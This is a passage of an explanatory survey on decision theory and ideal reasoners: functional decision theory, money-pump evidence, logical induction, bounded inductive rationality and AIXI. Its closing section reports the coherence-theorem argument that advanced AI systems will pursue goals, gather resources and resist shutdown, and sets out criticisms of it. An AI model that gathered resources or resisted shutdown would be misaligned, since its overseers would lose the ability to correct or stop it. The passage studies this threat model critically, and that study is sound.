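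Some causal decision theorists have looked for a test of their own. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* distinguishes doing well because of your opportunities from doing well because of your decisions, and constructs a different problem in which the argument from riches counts against evidential decision theory. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer comes to think that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create over the long run, rather than how much they have. Two-boxers do well by that standard, since each adds $1,000 to whatever was coming to her, but one-boxers have no reason to accept it.

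### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a theory whose followers get rich in Newcomb's problem and elsewhere. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposes that an agent should think of her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and choose the output that would have the best results, counting its effects wherever anyone computes that function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented the theory in a leading philosophy journal.

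Suppose you and an exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each of you either cooperates or defects. You each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects, because defecting earns $1,000 more whatever the twin does. A functional decision theorist reasons that she and her twin can't reach different conclusions, just as two working calculators can't give different answers to 6288 + 1048. She therefore compares only the cases where both do the same thing, and cooperates. She also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because an accurate predictor has in effect worked out the same function she uses to decide.

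Evidential decision theorists make the same choices in both cases, but disagree with functional decision theorists when a correlation has some other source. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. On a simple reading of evidential decision theory, you shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion. A functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion isn't computing her decision. Evidential decision theorists often reply that you will already have noticed your craving, so smoking gives you no further evidence of the lesion.

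Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, offer a case meant to avoid that reply. An investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the investor perfectly, will send a letter asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or there is a scandal and the investor won't. The letter explains all this. Evidential decision theorists pay when they get the letter, because paying is then evidence that there is no scandal. But an investor who would pay gets the letter 99.6% of the time and loses about $100 million on average, counting the occasional scandal, while one who would refuse loses only $600,000 on average (0.004 × $150 million). Evidential decision theorists therefore do worse on average here, which is awkward for anyone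 who uses average winnings as the test in Newcomb's problem.

In another case, a blackmailer can publish something that would cost you $1,000,000, and demands $1,000 to stop it. She sends the demand only if she predicts that you will pay. Causal and evidential decision theorists both pay once they receive the demand, so she sends it to them. A functional decision theorist refuses, and therefore rarely receives one. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for always paying. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, so the functional decision theorist would pay.

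For any decision theory, we can easily invent a problem in which its followers lose, such as one where a mind-reader gives a million to everyone except them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare theories only on *fair problems*, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the payoff doesn't depend on why you take one box. They know of no fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than a rival.

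Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness exactly. Suppose players face a copy of Fiona, a functional decision theorist, and lose if they make the same choice as the copy. The outcome depends only on what each player does, yet Fiona is bound to lose because she makes the same choice as her copy, while others may win. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead compare her with a causal decision theorist playing against a copy of himself, but they have no general method for finding the matching problem for a different agent.

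Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that this notion of fairness is tailored to functional decision theory. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome depends on what is in the opaque box, which you can't control. Schwarz adds that which theory wins depends on how we measure success. If both boxes are transparent and you see the million, you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one, but a functional decision theorist leaves the $1,000 behind.

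A defender replied that if the predictor is infallible, two-boxers never see the million. Schwarz answered that he had meant predictors who are very reliable but sometimes wrong. He accepts that selfish functional decision theorists often do better on average across a population. But he prefers to compare results over a wide range of problems, regardless of how people came to face them, and by that measure causal decision theorists usually do better. He concedes that he can't prove his measure is the right one.

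One of his cases is a problem for functional decision theory on either measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So he follows the theory, has children and is miserable, while a causal decision theorist in his position stays childless and content.

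In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill gives a more dramatic case. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now dead, put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box. If she had expected you to take the left box, she would have left it empty. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. A functional decision theorist takes the left box, even though the bomb is in plain sight. MacAskill thinks that when you know exactly what each option will bring, you should take the better one, and that any theory that denies this is wrong.

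Abram Demski, who works on related theories, replied that we should judge whole policies by the probabilities that held before the prediction. Going right costs $100 almost every time. Going left is free except once in a trillion trillion cases, when the agent burns to death, so it is the better policy unless that death is as bad as losing $10²⁶. The arithmetic is correct, but someone looking at the bomb already knows she is in the rare case. Demski also thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should explain how people come to be in it.

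MacAskill suspects that the two sides are answering different questions. Causal and evidential decision theory are meant to determine which act is right. When Yudkowsky and Soares say that followers of functional decision theory "achieve more utility", they seem to be asking which way of making decisions would serve someone best over a lifetime. That question is partly empirical, since the answer depends on how many predictors there are and what they reward. A simulation could help answer it for a specified world, but MacAskill expects the best procedure to be a collection of rough rules, unlike any of the three theories. A causal decision theorist can also say that it is best to be the sort of person who cooperates with her twin, but that cooperating is still a mistake. Functional decision theorists deny that both can be true, and comparing winnings doesn't show who is right.

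His other main objection concerns how the predictor makes her prediction. Suppose she bases it on nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't computing your decision function, so functional decision theory seems to recommend taking both, even though one-boxers are still richer on average. Yudkowsky and Soares could call this problem unfair because the money depends on nationality. But many people's reasons for taking one box have nothing to do with how the predictor works.

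### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer fails to get a million dollars but never loses anything she had. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that she is free to refuse but accepts, and she loses money on average. A seller offers you two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

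Whichever box you buy has a 25% chance of containing $3, so you lose 25 cents on average (0.25 × 3 − 1). But a causal decision theorist treats the contents as fixed. At least one box must contain $3, because you can't buy both. Her probabilities for money in the two boxes therefore add up to at least 1, which means at least one of them is a half or more. She values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it for $1.

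The loss becomes certain if the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. On Monday, the causal decision theorist expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so she pays the 20 cents. She could have kept her money by refusing both offers.

The argument assumes that the seller can predict the buyer and that the buyer has no source of randomness the seller can't foresee. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller needs only a slight advantage over guessing. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A causal decision theorist will value one of them at $1.05 or more, but will get only about 95 cents on average. People are often at least this predictable. A rock-paper-scissors program reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. In the $3 version, a buyer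 who tosses a coin to choose a box will find the money half the time and gain 50 cents on average. But causal decision theorists have no reason to prefer tossing the coin, since by their calculation it is never better than buying the more promising box. A seller who can see the coin could also remove the money from both boxes whenever a buyer tosses one.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the case a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory. It seems more damaging than Newcomb's problem, because the main argument for two-boxing doesn't support buying a box. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better than taking only the opaque one, whatever it contains, but buying a particular box is worse than buying neither if that box is empty. This leaves room for a compromise in which someone considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution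 that is worst for it. They will refuse to buy a box but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Do incoherent people lose money?

The seller of boxes is imaginary, but exploitation also features in arguments for the ordinary axioms, and there we can check whether anyone loses money. The usual example is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) starts with someone who owns A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She swaps A for C, swaps C for B, and then pays a dollar to get A back. If her preferences stay the same, a trader can repeat this until she runs out of money.

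She can avoid this by thinking ahead. She knows that if she swaps C for B, she will then pay to swap B for A and end up with A minus a dollar, which she likes less than C. So she keeps C and pays nothing, though her preferences are still circular. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for people who plan ahead, but these work only if the trader knows their preferences and controls the order of the offers.

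In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) searched for evidence that real people suffer such losses. They found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive preferences, but none showed a person being exploited repeatedly. They found no demonstrated loss in 200 publications on independence of irrelevant alternatives either. They also asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They thought only one of the ten studies suggested was worth a closer look, and its bets were hypothetical.

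Their best evidence comes from preference reversals. In one well-known pair of gambles, the safer one offers a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1, while the riskier one offers an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. They are worth $3.86 and $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Suppose someone prices the safer gamble at $3 and the riskier one at $5. A trader can sell her the riskier gamble for $5, swap it for the safer one, which she prefers, and buy that back for $3. She is then $2 poorer and holds neither gamble.

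Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on such reversals and related effects, but only four tested whether people lost money as a result. In one experiment, a third of choices were reversals at first, but after nine rounds of trading fewer than 5% were. In another, the number of reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. In a third, all but 2 of 54 participants stopped within three rounds. The fourth reduced the average cost of each reversal by 39% but didn't make reversals rarer.

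Arkes and colleagues conclude that incoherence is not enough to call someone irrational, and argue that it can even be sensible. Amartya Sen gives the example of a polite guest who leaves the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. The guest's choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives if the only outcomes are "apple" and "no apple", but not if taking the last apple counts as a different outcome from taking one of two, so the guest may not be incoherent.

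Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, surveyed 125 economists about a screening test for prostate cancer to see whether inconsistent beliefs do harm outside the laboratory. They found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs went with inaccurate beliefs or economic loss, but a survey of this size could easily miss a modest link.

Arkes and colleagues caution that a lack of evidence for costs isn't evidence that there are none. Many researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test. Arkes and colleagues also relied on search terms such as "money pump", so they could have missed studies that describe costly choices in other words. Some violations cost money even when no trader exploits them. For example, Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects who chose a plainly worse lottery chose one worth about 5 cents less on average than the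 alternative. One reviewer objected that many analysts in financial markets look for incoherence to exploit. Arkes and colleagues replied that market mistakes need not be incoherent, and gave the example of share prices that vary with the weather.

Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, still sees little sign that incoherence has measurable costs, and would limit the axioms to what Savage called small worlds, where people know every possible state and consequence. But the trading experiments partly support the money-pump argument, since participants lost money to traders and most then stopped reversing their preferences. Outside the laboratory, traders have to find such people, learn their preferences and make enough from them to justify the effort. Where they can't, people can remain incoherent for years without losing money to them.

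## By what standards has logical induction been judged?

A trader can exploit circular preferences only after finding out what they are. Similarly, a bookmaker who bets with a student about a logical truth she is unsure of can count on a profit only if he has the proof. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed disregarding bookmakers who would need too long to find such bets. Their paper, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), defines a reasoner whose credences cannot be exploited for ever by any betting strategy that can be computed quickly, and proves that a computer program could be such a reasoner.

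Ordinary probability theory rules out the student's doubts. Let D be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If D is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. By the probability axioms, a statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it. A coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of D as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If D is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, and her credence in D must be 0. Her credence can lie between 0 and 1 only for statements that the axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor refute.

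The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950. Later writers, including the philosopher Ian Hacking in 1967, suggested that a reasoner need not respect an implication until she has proved it. This allows doubt before a proof is found but doesn't settle how much doubt is reasonable.

### Prices, traders and exploitation

Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as prices in a market that opens once a day. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a credence of 0.5. Their definition has four parts.

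1. *Prices.* Each day, a program sets a price between 0 and $1 for every statement in some formal language.
2. *Proofs.* Another program publishes a growing list of proved statements. On day n, for instance, it might list every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
3. *Traders.* A trader is a program that decides each day which shares to buy and sell at the current prices. It must work out its strategy for day n in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰.
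4. *Exploitation.* To value a trader's holdings, consider every way of labelling statements true or false that is consistent with the proofs published so far. The trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed level but rise above every level.

Prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* if no polynomial-time trader exploits them, and a reasoner with such prices is a *logical inductor*. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents for ever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked $5 by then. From that day on, every share is worth $1 under every permitted labelling, so the trader's total profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

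In other cases a trader exploits the market although the reasoner who sets the prices loses no money. Suppose the price of a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute falls towards zero. A trader can buy one share when the price is below 50 cents, another when it is below 25 cents, another when it is below 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it owns grows without limit. No proof will ever rule the statement out, so there is always a permitted labelling under which each share is worth $1. The trader therefore counts as exploiting the market, though its shares never pay anything. So the criterion forbids a reasoner from becoming certain that an undecided statement is false. This may be a good rule, but it has to be justified by something other than the threat of losing money.

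### A market that no trader can exploit

It isn't obvious that any prices could satisfy the criterion. Arithmetic can express the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". At 40 cents the statement is true, so traders should buy it, and at 60 cents it is false, so they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. A trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must then do neither at some price in between.

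The logical induction algorithm lists all the polynomial-time traders and gives each one a series of budgets, so that a trader with a budget of b dollars can never lose more than b. It then merges them into one combined trader, in which the kth trader with a budget of b has a weight of 2^(−k−b). The weights shrink fast enough to limit the combined trader's total losses. If any trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too.

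Each day the algorithm works out how the giant would respond to different prices, and searches for prices at which the giant can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result about continuous functions, guarantees that such prices exist. The giant's gains can never add up to more than $1, so neither the giant nor any trader inside it exploits the market.

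This search is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They want readers to compare it with other ideal theories of reasoning, not with software that people use.

### A late digit of π

Any laptop can calculate the 87,653rd digit of π, so Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence of statements about much later digits to find out what a reasoner should believe when she can't calculate the answer. The nth statement is that a certain digit is a 7, and the positions of these digits increase so fast that the statement is proved or refuted only long after day n.

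Suppose a tenth of these statements are true but the market prices each at 5 cents on its day. A trader that buys 100 shares will pay $5 and collect about $10. It can limit its risk by waiting for each share to be settled before buying the next. If the prices were 20 cents, it would sell shares instead, taking in $20 for every 100 and paying out about $10. Its gains would grow without limit in both cases, so a logical inductor's price for the nth statement on day n must approach 10 cents. Once the proof program settles a statement, its price moves to $0 or $1.

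This is the credence most people would consider sensible, and the idea that a theory should permit it goes back at least to Savage in 1967. The theorem assumes that no quick method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. If 7s were more common whenever n was even, some trader would profit from this until the prices reflected it. The theorem concerns the whole sequence and does not determine the price of any particular digit.

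### What the theorems guarantee, and when

Garrabrant and colleagues prove dozens of other theorems about logical inductors, mostly by describing a trader that would get rich if the theorem were false. For example, the price of every statement converges, because a trader could otherwise keep buying when it was low and selling when it was high. The final prices are coherent, meaning that every provable statement is priced at $1, every refutable statement at $0, and undecided statements in accordance with the probability axioms.

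A much simpler reasoner could get the theorems to $1 and the refutable statements to 0 by pricing everything at 0 and raising each statement's price to $1 when a proof appears. Logical inductors differ from it by recognising patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this for all inputs at once. Running the program proves it for any single input, but each run takes far longer than the last. When n is large enough, a logical inductor is almost certain by day n that the nth output will be 0, 1 or 2, and its prices for the three possibilities add up to about $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

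Logical inductors are also well calibrated in a limited sense. Among the statements to which one assigns a probability of about 80%, the proportion that are true approaches 80% if it converges, which it may not. For example, statements might come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where everything in a group is true if a particular digit far into π, different for each group, is even and false if it is odd. A sensible reasoner who can't predict these digits gives every statement a probability of 50%. But each group is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined, so at least 90% of the statements so far are true after a true group, and at most 10% after a false one. She therefore appears badly calibrated most of the time, even though she has made no mistake.

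Other theorems concern a logical inductor's beliefs about itself. Suppose it prices a statement at 30 cents. If it assumes that it will later price the statement above 95 cents, its price given that assumption is at least about 95 cents, so it trusts its future judgement. If a statement amounts to "my price for this statement on day n is below 80 cents", the price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows, so closely that no trader can predict which side of 80 cents it will fall on.

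All these results hold only in the limit. For any margin of error, there is a day after which the prices stay within it, but the theorems don't specify which day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for some purposes nobody could calculate it. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement and any price below $1, a day after which the statement would stay above that price if it had a proof. A second program could then decide whether any given statement has a proof. It would search for a proof while checking whether the statement's price was still too low after any of these deadlines. If there was no proof, the price would settle below $1 and so miss a deadline. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide whether a proof exists for every statement of arithmetic, so this limitation applies to every logical inductor.

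Another theorem shows that a logical inductor remains one if you change its prices on only finitely many days. You could set every price to 0 on day 23, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2", and it would still satisfy the criterion. A mathematician's credences over a whole career, however foolish, could therefore be the first part of a logical inductor's. So, unlike Carnot's theorem, which limits what an engine can do today, the criterion gives us no grounds to criticise anyone with a finite life.

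### One criterion, many properties

Garrabrant and colleagues base their case for logical induction on a list of 17 properties that a good reasoner might have. They designed their algorithm to have two of them: a program can compute its credences, and nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice. They then proved that ten more follow. They regard this as evidence that the logical induction criterion captures part of what good reasoning is, just as the many consequences of avoiding Dutch books support probability theory. In Carnap's terms, they are claiming that their explication is fruitful.

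Most of the properties on the list are older than the theorem. This matters because such an argument would be worth little if the properties had been chosen to suit the theorem. Good, Hacking, Savage, Carnap and the logician Haim Gaifman had asked for many of them decades before. Some are also hard to obtain. A theory that Marcus Hutter and three co-authors published in 2013 gives mathematical statements probabilities with attractive properties, but no program can even approximate those probabilities.

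Garrabrant and colleagues chose how to turn the informal goals into exact statements, and some of the goals became weaker as a result. They want credences to be roughly coherent at every stage because a reasoner might otherwise be 100% sure of two incompatible claims until it calculated the answer. Their theorem rules this out for sufficiently late pairs in a sequence, but does not rule it out for any particular pair. They acknowledge that people may disagree about how well the algorithm achieves properties it has only in the limit.

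The ten consequences are also less independent than they look. A quick program can profit from any error it can detect and bet on, so it is not very surprising that a market without such profits lacks many kinds of detectable error. The results about self-reference are more impressive, because paradoxes like the one about the 50-cent price had caused trouble for earlier theories.

The algorithm lacks three of the five remaining properties, and it is unclear whether it has the other two. The shorter conference version by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, lists only the twelve properties that the algorithm has. Readers of that version alone would think the algorithm had every property it was judged by.

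One of the missing properties comes from Gaifman. As a reasoner sees more and more instances of a true generalisation about numbers, with each instance eventually appearing, she should approach certainty that it is true. Will Sawin and Abram Demski had proved in 2013 that no computable method can combine this with a weak form of coherence and an open mind about unproved statements. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore had to drop a property from the list, and they dropped Gaifman's. A logical inductor that works from the usual axioms of arithmetic comes to expect that no proof of any length you specify will derive a contradiction from them, yet it never becomes certain that they are consistent. Whether this is caution or excessive doubt is a matter for considered judgement, since the mathematics shows only that a reasoner can't have every property on the list.

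The algorithm is also inefficient, and it has no way to prioritize particular questions. A user who wanted its probability for Goldbach's conjecture could not make it work on that first.

### Impossible suppositions, old evidence and early beliefs

In 1993 a mathematician could say that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Now that Andrew Wiles has proved the theorem, logic permits any conclusion from the same supposition, because anything follows from a contradiction. The earlier answer still seems better. A logical inductor may give similarly sensible answers while a question is open, but no theorem guarantees that it will. Once it assigns a supposition probability 0, the definition of conditional probability that Garrabrant and colleagues use gives every statement a probability of 1 on that supposition.

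One standard is whether a logical inductor's probabilities can guide decisions. An agent that runs a fixed program can take only one action in a given situation, so asking what would happen if it did something else means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, report that because of this difficulty, the obvious approach of maximising expected utility with those probabilities fails, as Scott Garrabrant pointed out in 2017. Suppose the agent wrongly thinks that turning right would be disastrous and becomes sure that it will turn left. Bets about what happens if it turns right are then never settled, so no trader profits by correcting the mistake. The agent could avoid this by occasionally choosing at random, but neither Garrabrant nor Oesterheld and colleagues think rationality should require it to.

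Logical inductors do slightly better with old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory when Einstein explained it in 1915, and the explanation counted strongly in favour of general relativity. An ideal Bayesian would have considered Einstein's theory from the start and credited it as soon as the observations came in, so she can't learn from old evidence in this way. In a logical inductor, a trader that joins the market late can still profit from patterns in old data. But the algorithm finds new theories only by going through every possible program, which doesn't explain how Einstein found his.

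Logical induction is also hard to combine with updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything. If the agent is logically omniscient, its original beliefs already cover everything it might observe, and learning only eliminates possibilities. But a logical inductor starts out ignorant of elementary logic, and the probabilities it first assigns can be almost anything. If it uses them to choose a policy, it relies on its worst judgements. If it waits for better ones, it has already updated on the mathematics it learned in the meantime.

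Researchers found all these problems by working through definitions and imaginary cases. Nobody had to run the algorithm.

### Judging advice by its results

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid impossible suppositions by never asking what reward an untaken option would have given. Their agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. It also has a list of *hypotheses*, which are programs that each output a recommended option and the reward to expect from it. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions.

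- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its advice, and in those tests the rewards must have fallen short of the promises by an ever-growing total.

Suppose that in each round one option pays the value of a very late binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays a known sum, such as 0.6. Standard theory recommends calculating the digit, which is useless advice if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. Under the new definition, one hypothesis might recommend the known sum and promise exactly that amount. The option always pays what was promised, so the agent can't keep estimating that it will earn less. Another hypothesis might recommend the digit and promise 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, choosing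 them pays 0.5 on average, so the agent's estimates can't stay below 0.49 either. The same is true of 0.499 or any other promise below 0.5. Since the agent must also earn what it estimates, it has to learn to take the known sum when that sum is above 0.5 and the digit when the sum is below 0.5.

The definition also handles an offer based on the case of the seller who predicts which box you will buy. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this very situation, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew it would choose A would know that B was worth 1 and switch to B, but if it knew it would choose B, it would know that B was worth nothing and switch to A. So no agent can know what both options are worth and always choose the better one. An agent that satisfies the two conditions learns to take A almost every time, because a hypothesis that recommends A and predicts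 a payoff of 0.5 is always right.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a program can satisfy the conditions by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The winner pays its bid, chooses the agent's action and collects the reward. Small regular allowances let hypotheses with little wealth compete again. The program needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and far less than the algorithm for logical induction.

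The standard here is "normative appeal", meaning that agents who satisfy the theory behave sensibly in cases where we know what sensible behaviour is. Not everyone will agree about the cases. For example, these agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, which a causal decision theorist will call irrational even though it makes them richer. Two of them can also learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each considers only its reward in the current round. But the theorem that shows this also allows them to settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee for itself, so it predicts little about what they will do.

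The guarantees again hold only in the limit. The agent also ignores how a choice affects later rounds, so requiring it to keep testing hypotheses is reasonable only where no single test can do lasting damage.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Garrabrant and colleagues modelled their work partly on a theory that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. *Solomonoff induction* predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s by considering every program that might be producing it. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so simpler explanations count for more. The predictor discards programs whose output doesn't match the sequence so far, then combines the remaining programs' predictions for the next bit according to their weights.

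Suppose a 100-bit program is producing the sequence. Whenever the majority predicts the wrong bit, at least half of the remaining weight is removed. The total starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^(−100), the weight of the correct program, which is never removed. So the majority can be wrong at most 100 times. Logical induction has no comparable guarantee. But no program can carry out Solomonoff induction, since none can determine in general which programs will ever produce another bit.

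The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of *universal machine*, a machine that can run any program. This choice matters little for prediction in the long run. If translating from one language to another takes 50 extra bits, the limit on wrong votes rises from 100 to at most 150.

In 2000 Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action. His ideal agent, *AIXI*, considers every program that might be its environment, weights each one in the same way, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter proved that AIXI is optimal in several senses, and many people took it as a definition of perfect intelligence.

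In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that these results mean much less than they seem to. One of the results is that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other way of behaving does at least as well in every computable environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that every way of behaving has this property, even doing nothing, roughly because some environment rewards exactly that behaviour.

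They also showed that a bad choice of language can make AIXI perform badly. Suppose the shortest programs in some language describe worlds where any departure from a fixed routine means no reward ever again. AIXI then begins almost certain that it would lose all future reward by departing from the routine. As long as the routine earns a modest reward, AIXI keeps to it and never discovers that this belief is false. A predictor can recover from a bad choice of language because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes.

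Another earlier result was that AIXI gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence, its average reward across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. This result also depends on the language used to measure simplicity. If AIXI's own language is badly chosen, it scores close to the minimum when the weights come from a different language. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of universal machine, and nobody has an objective way to make that choice.

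Hutter's earlier proofs contained no error. The new theorems undermined the adequacy claim that his definition of "optimal" matched the word's ordinary meaning. They did so without any experiment, and it is hard to see how one could have helped, since nobody can build AIXI.

### What could an experiment compare?

The theorem about changing finitely many prices means that no finite set of observations could show that a reasoner isn't a logical inductor, so an experiment would have to test something more specific. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest taking a limited subject, a collection of simple and fast traders, and a standard method for finding prices at which those traders nearly stop trading, then checking whether the prices come to follow logical patterns. In 2016 they called this an empirical question that "remains to be tested". Oesterheld and colleagues likewise leave open whether their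 theory can help to build better systems.

A fair test might be to have such a program predict the outputs of slow computations, and to compare its Brier score with that of a simple baseline whose probability for each claim is the fraction of similar past claims that were true. People would have a reason to use the program if it did better than the baseline. If it did worse, the choice of traders or the method for finding prices might be at fault, and the theorems would be unaffected.

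Experiments with AIXI have the same problem. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a scaled-down version that learned to play simple games, including noughts and crosses and a small form of Pac-Man. Because it used a narrow family of models instead of all programs, its success is evidence that this family suits those games, but hardly shows that AIXI is optimal.

Observation would matter more if economists used logical inductors to describe people. Garrabrant and colleagues expect that logical inductors can already replace logically omniscient agents in economics and game theory. An economist who tried this would need to predict what people believe after a week or a year, but the criterion alone allows any beliefs at that stage. She would have to specify which traders are in the market and how much weight each has at the start, and she would then be using her data to test those choices.

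## Do theorems about ideal agents predict what AI systems do?

Researchers who worry about advanced AI have often used theorems about ideal agents to predict that capable AI systems will act as expected utility maximisers. Unlike a norm, this prediction can turn out to be false. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out the usual argument for it in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The argument relies on the idea of a dominated strategy, which does worse than some available alternative in at least one way the agent cares about, and better in none. An example is paying a dollar to get back what you started with.

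1. If we can't represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent such agents as maximising expected utility.

People who give this argument typically add that such agents will probably pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown. Step 1 is supposed to be mathematics, while step 2 is a prediction about what training will produce. Whether an agent would gather resources or resist shutdown depends on its utility function, which no representation theorem specifies.

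### Does every behaviour maximise something?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that step 3 rules out almost nothing, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that whatever an agent's history, some utility function rates that history above every other. For example, a creature that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to its exact series of twitches and 0 to everything else, though nobody would say that it pursues a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

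The trick depends on redescribing outcomes, which can also protect transitivity from any evidence. A robot that keeps circling through three rooms has circular preferences if the outcomes are rooms, but if the outcomes are whole histories, it may simply prefer those in which it keeps circling. So nobody can predict what a coherent agent will do without specifying what its utility depends on.

Defenders of the argument reply that developers reward AI systems for results, and a robot that runs in circles will score badly, so training will tend to remove the habit. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed systems, and Shah worries about them too. But it depends on how developers train AI, and the theorems add little to it.

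AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) argues that agents face some pressure to become more coherent, because whatever an agent cares about, it will do best by giving those things consistent values and maximising the expected total. The strength of this pressure depends on the circumstances. People in trading experiments gave up most of their preference reversals within a few rounds, but people who never face such trades may keep theirs for life.

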